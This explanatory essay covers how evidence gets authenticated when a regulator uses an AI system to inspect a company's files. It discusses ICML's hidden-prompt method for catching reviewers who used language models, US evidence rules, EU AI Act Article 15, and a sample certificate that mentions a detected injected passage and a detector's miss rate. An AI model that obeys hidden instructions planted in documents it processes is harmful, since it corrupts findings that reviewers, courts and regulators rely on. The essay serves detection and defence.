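In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to use them at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review.

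The random draw lets the organisers calculate the risk of a false accusation without knowing how reviewers write. If an honest review happens to contain k phrases from the list, the chance that it contains both of the chosen ones is roughly:

(k / 170,000)²

For a review with ten phrases from the list, that is about 1 in 290 million. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by anyone who had agreed to the ban at 1 in 10,000. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely reported finding the hidden text.

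ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers. Many reviewers were also authors, who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for that duty had broken the agreement.

The wording of the announcement is a good model for an investigator. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each reviewer used a language model at some point while writing the review, and they don't judge the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review. They explain the method, give the error rate, and admit that a reviewer could have removed the instruction or rewritten the model's answer. In their tests, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most models. The error rate of 0.0001 covers only false accusations, so it doesn't limit how many violations they missed.

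ICML could do this only because it had chosen the phrases in advance. If the organisers had become suspicious after the reviews came in, they would have had no phrases to look for.

NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, hid similar text in its papers later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer found some when he converted a PDF to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own.

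The regulator could make Auer's mistake with a contractor's invoice. The contractor, the company or an insider could have added a hidden line, and its wording won't show who did. Atito knew what her own paper contained, so she could tell that somebody else had added the text. Staff should get the contractor's own copy of the invoice before accusing anyone. If the line isn't in that copy, someone who handled the invoice later is more likely to have added it, although the contractor could also have removed it from the copy.

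### What American courts ask for

If the dispute reaches an American federal court, the judge has to decide whether to admit the regulator's evidence. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

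Two parts of Rule 902 let a qualified person authenticate electronic evidence with a written certification instead of appearing as a witness. Both require notice to the other side, so that it can object:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. The regulator could use it for the log of what the model received.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. JD Supra explains that the copy's hash must be identical to the original's, so the intake record suits this rule well.

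Above the Law (2018) describes the hash certification as a comparison between the document at collection and the same document when somebody prepares it for court. The certification therefore doesn't cover what happened before collection.

Neither certification shows that the model's findings are reliable. Furman points out that the other side can still object to authenticated computer output as unreliable. An expert who relies on AI has to show under Rule 702 that the method was sound. An official who merely ran the software and printed the list of 45 defects might avoid that requirement.

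Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the reliability standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 so that the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft's explanatory note lists questions that a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The regulator could answer these with its log, its stored inputs and its tests on valves of known condition.

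Rule 707 isn't law and may never be. The committee decided not to advance the revised draft, and Proskauer reports that its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

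The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally bar witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Under Bellin's definition, the official couldn't simply testify that the system found 45 defects. A court could still admit the statement if it met the conditions for admitting hearsay. Furman's committee considers hearsay rules poorly suited to AI, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

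The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which it may keep in reserve. Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence for that claim. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, even if the item had been certified under Rule 902. To challenge the company's valve photograph, the regulator would therefore need more than the fact that AI can produce such pictures. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't apply if somebody had painted over the crack by hand or typed white text into a PDF.

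The committee has moved slowly because courts have seen few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That figure counts only challenges, so it excludes fabrications that went unnoticed.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to the AI system rather than to the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text and a summary. High-risk systems must have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. Where appropriate, the systems must also have protections against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. The last category seems to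 cover prompt injection as well as adversarial perturbations, although the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

The EU has postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already cover. Annex III includes some law enforcement uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. An inspection that can lead only to an administrative fine may fall outside Annex III, so the regulator would need legal advice.

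Even when Article 15 applies, compliance won't show that nobody tampered with a particular delivery. A provider can take every appropriate measure, and an injection in a customer's files can still succeed. The accuracy figures in the instructions help somebody write a certificate, but they come from the provider's tests, not from the company's 1,200 files.

### A certificate for the 1,200 files

The certificate below is for a regulator that took the precautions from the start. The figures are invented. Each numbered sentence gives the claim, the check, the date, the error rate and what tampering remains possible.

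Certificate of 8 February 2027 on the company's delivery of 1,000 PDFs and 200 photographs

1. Integrity: The 1,200 files have not changed since 09:45 on 11 January 2027, because their SHA-256 hashes from that time matched again on 5 February; nobody has published a false match for SHA-256, but the company could have altered files before delivery, and two named employees had access for 25 minutes before the hashing.
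2. Provenance of 14 photographs: Checks on 12 January found trusted, unrevoked credentials covering the whole picture, which support the company's account of where these photographs came from; the error rate of such credentials is unknown, and somebody could have used a compromised phone or photographed a staged scene.
3. Provenance of the other 1,186 files: The company's countersignature of 11 January shows that it delivered these files; nobody tested who wrote or photographed them, so there is no error rate for authorship, and any of the names or dates in them could be false.
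4. Content of the PDFs: Between 12 and 14 January, detector version 3.2 screened the text prepared for the model, and officials who read the 43 flagged files found and removed one passage addressed to AI systems, on page 40 of a maintenance manual; the detector missed 12 of 300 test instructions (4%) and could miss more from somebody who had studied it.
5. Sample of the PDFs: Officials read all 120 PDFs about critical valves and 227 of the other 880, drawn at random on 23 January, and found nothing more by 5 February; with 95% confidence, at most nine further PDFs among the 880 contain an alteration that officials would recognise, but there could be any number that they would not.
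6. Content of the photographs: The final verdict on each photograph is the one an engineer reached on 21 January without seeing the model's answer; the engineer misjudged 1 of 50 test photographs (2%), and a photograph with a crack painted over could have deceived the engineer too.
7. Completeness: On 20 January the model received all 1,200 files except page 40 of the manual, according to a log timestamped that evening; a second run the next day gave the same verdicts for 1,188 files (99%), but the operator could have logged a prompt different from the one sent.

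This certificate does not cover documents the company withheld, the model's training, the library of past inspections or whether the files are true. The regulator will amend it if a later discovery weakens any method named here.

Each person should sign the sentences that describe their own work. The engineer can vouch for sentence 6 but knows nothing about the hashes, and a court may want to question whoever computed them. The regulator should attach the signed root, the log's final hash, the random draw and the results of its tests, so that the company can repeat the calculations.

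The 4% in sentence 4 is the miss rate for individual test instructions, not the chance that this delivery contains an injection. The 99% in sentence 7 measures only how much the answers vary between runs, and a slanted prompt used in both runs could produce the same wrong verdicts twice.

The next version describes the same work in words that a hurried office might prefer.

| Overclaiming sentence | Fault |
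|---|---|
| "Nobody has tampered with the 1,200 files." | Merges separate claims and gives no starting moment, so readers may assume it covers the years before delivery |
| "Cryptographic hashes prove that the photographs are genuine." | A fake photograph also has a hash, and only 14 photographs had credentials that support their origin |
| "Our detector is 99% accurate, so the text is 99% certain to be safe." | Doesn't name the test or the version, and treats a score on test files as the probability that this delivery is clean |
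| "We found no remaining hidden instructions, so there are none." | Treats a search for known techniques as proof that nothing is there |
| "A random sample confirmed that the other PDFs are clean." | Leaves out the sample size and the nine further altered files that the result allows |
| "The AI system read every file in full." | Omits page 40 and cites no log that anyone could check |
| "The findings are reliable under Rule 902 and Article 15." | Rule 902 concerns authenticity, and Article 15 concerns the system and doesn't yet apply |
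| "This certificate is permanently valid." | Ignores later breaks in keys, devices and software |

Several of these sentences could be true, but the regulator's checks can't establish them, and a reader can't tell which parts rest on evidence.

The regulator that hashed nothing until September would have to write a much weaker certificate. If it kept only the original files and found no older copies elsewhere, it could certify their integrity only from September onward. It could still scan the files, check their credentials and have an engineer judge the photographs. On completeness, it would have to write that it can't establish which files the model received in February.
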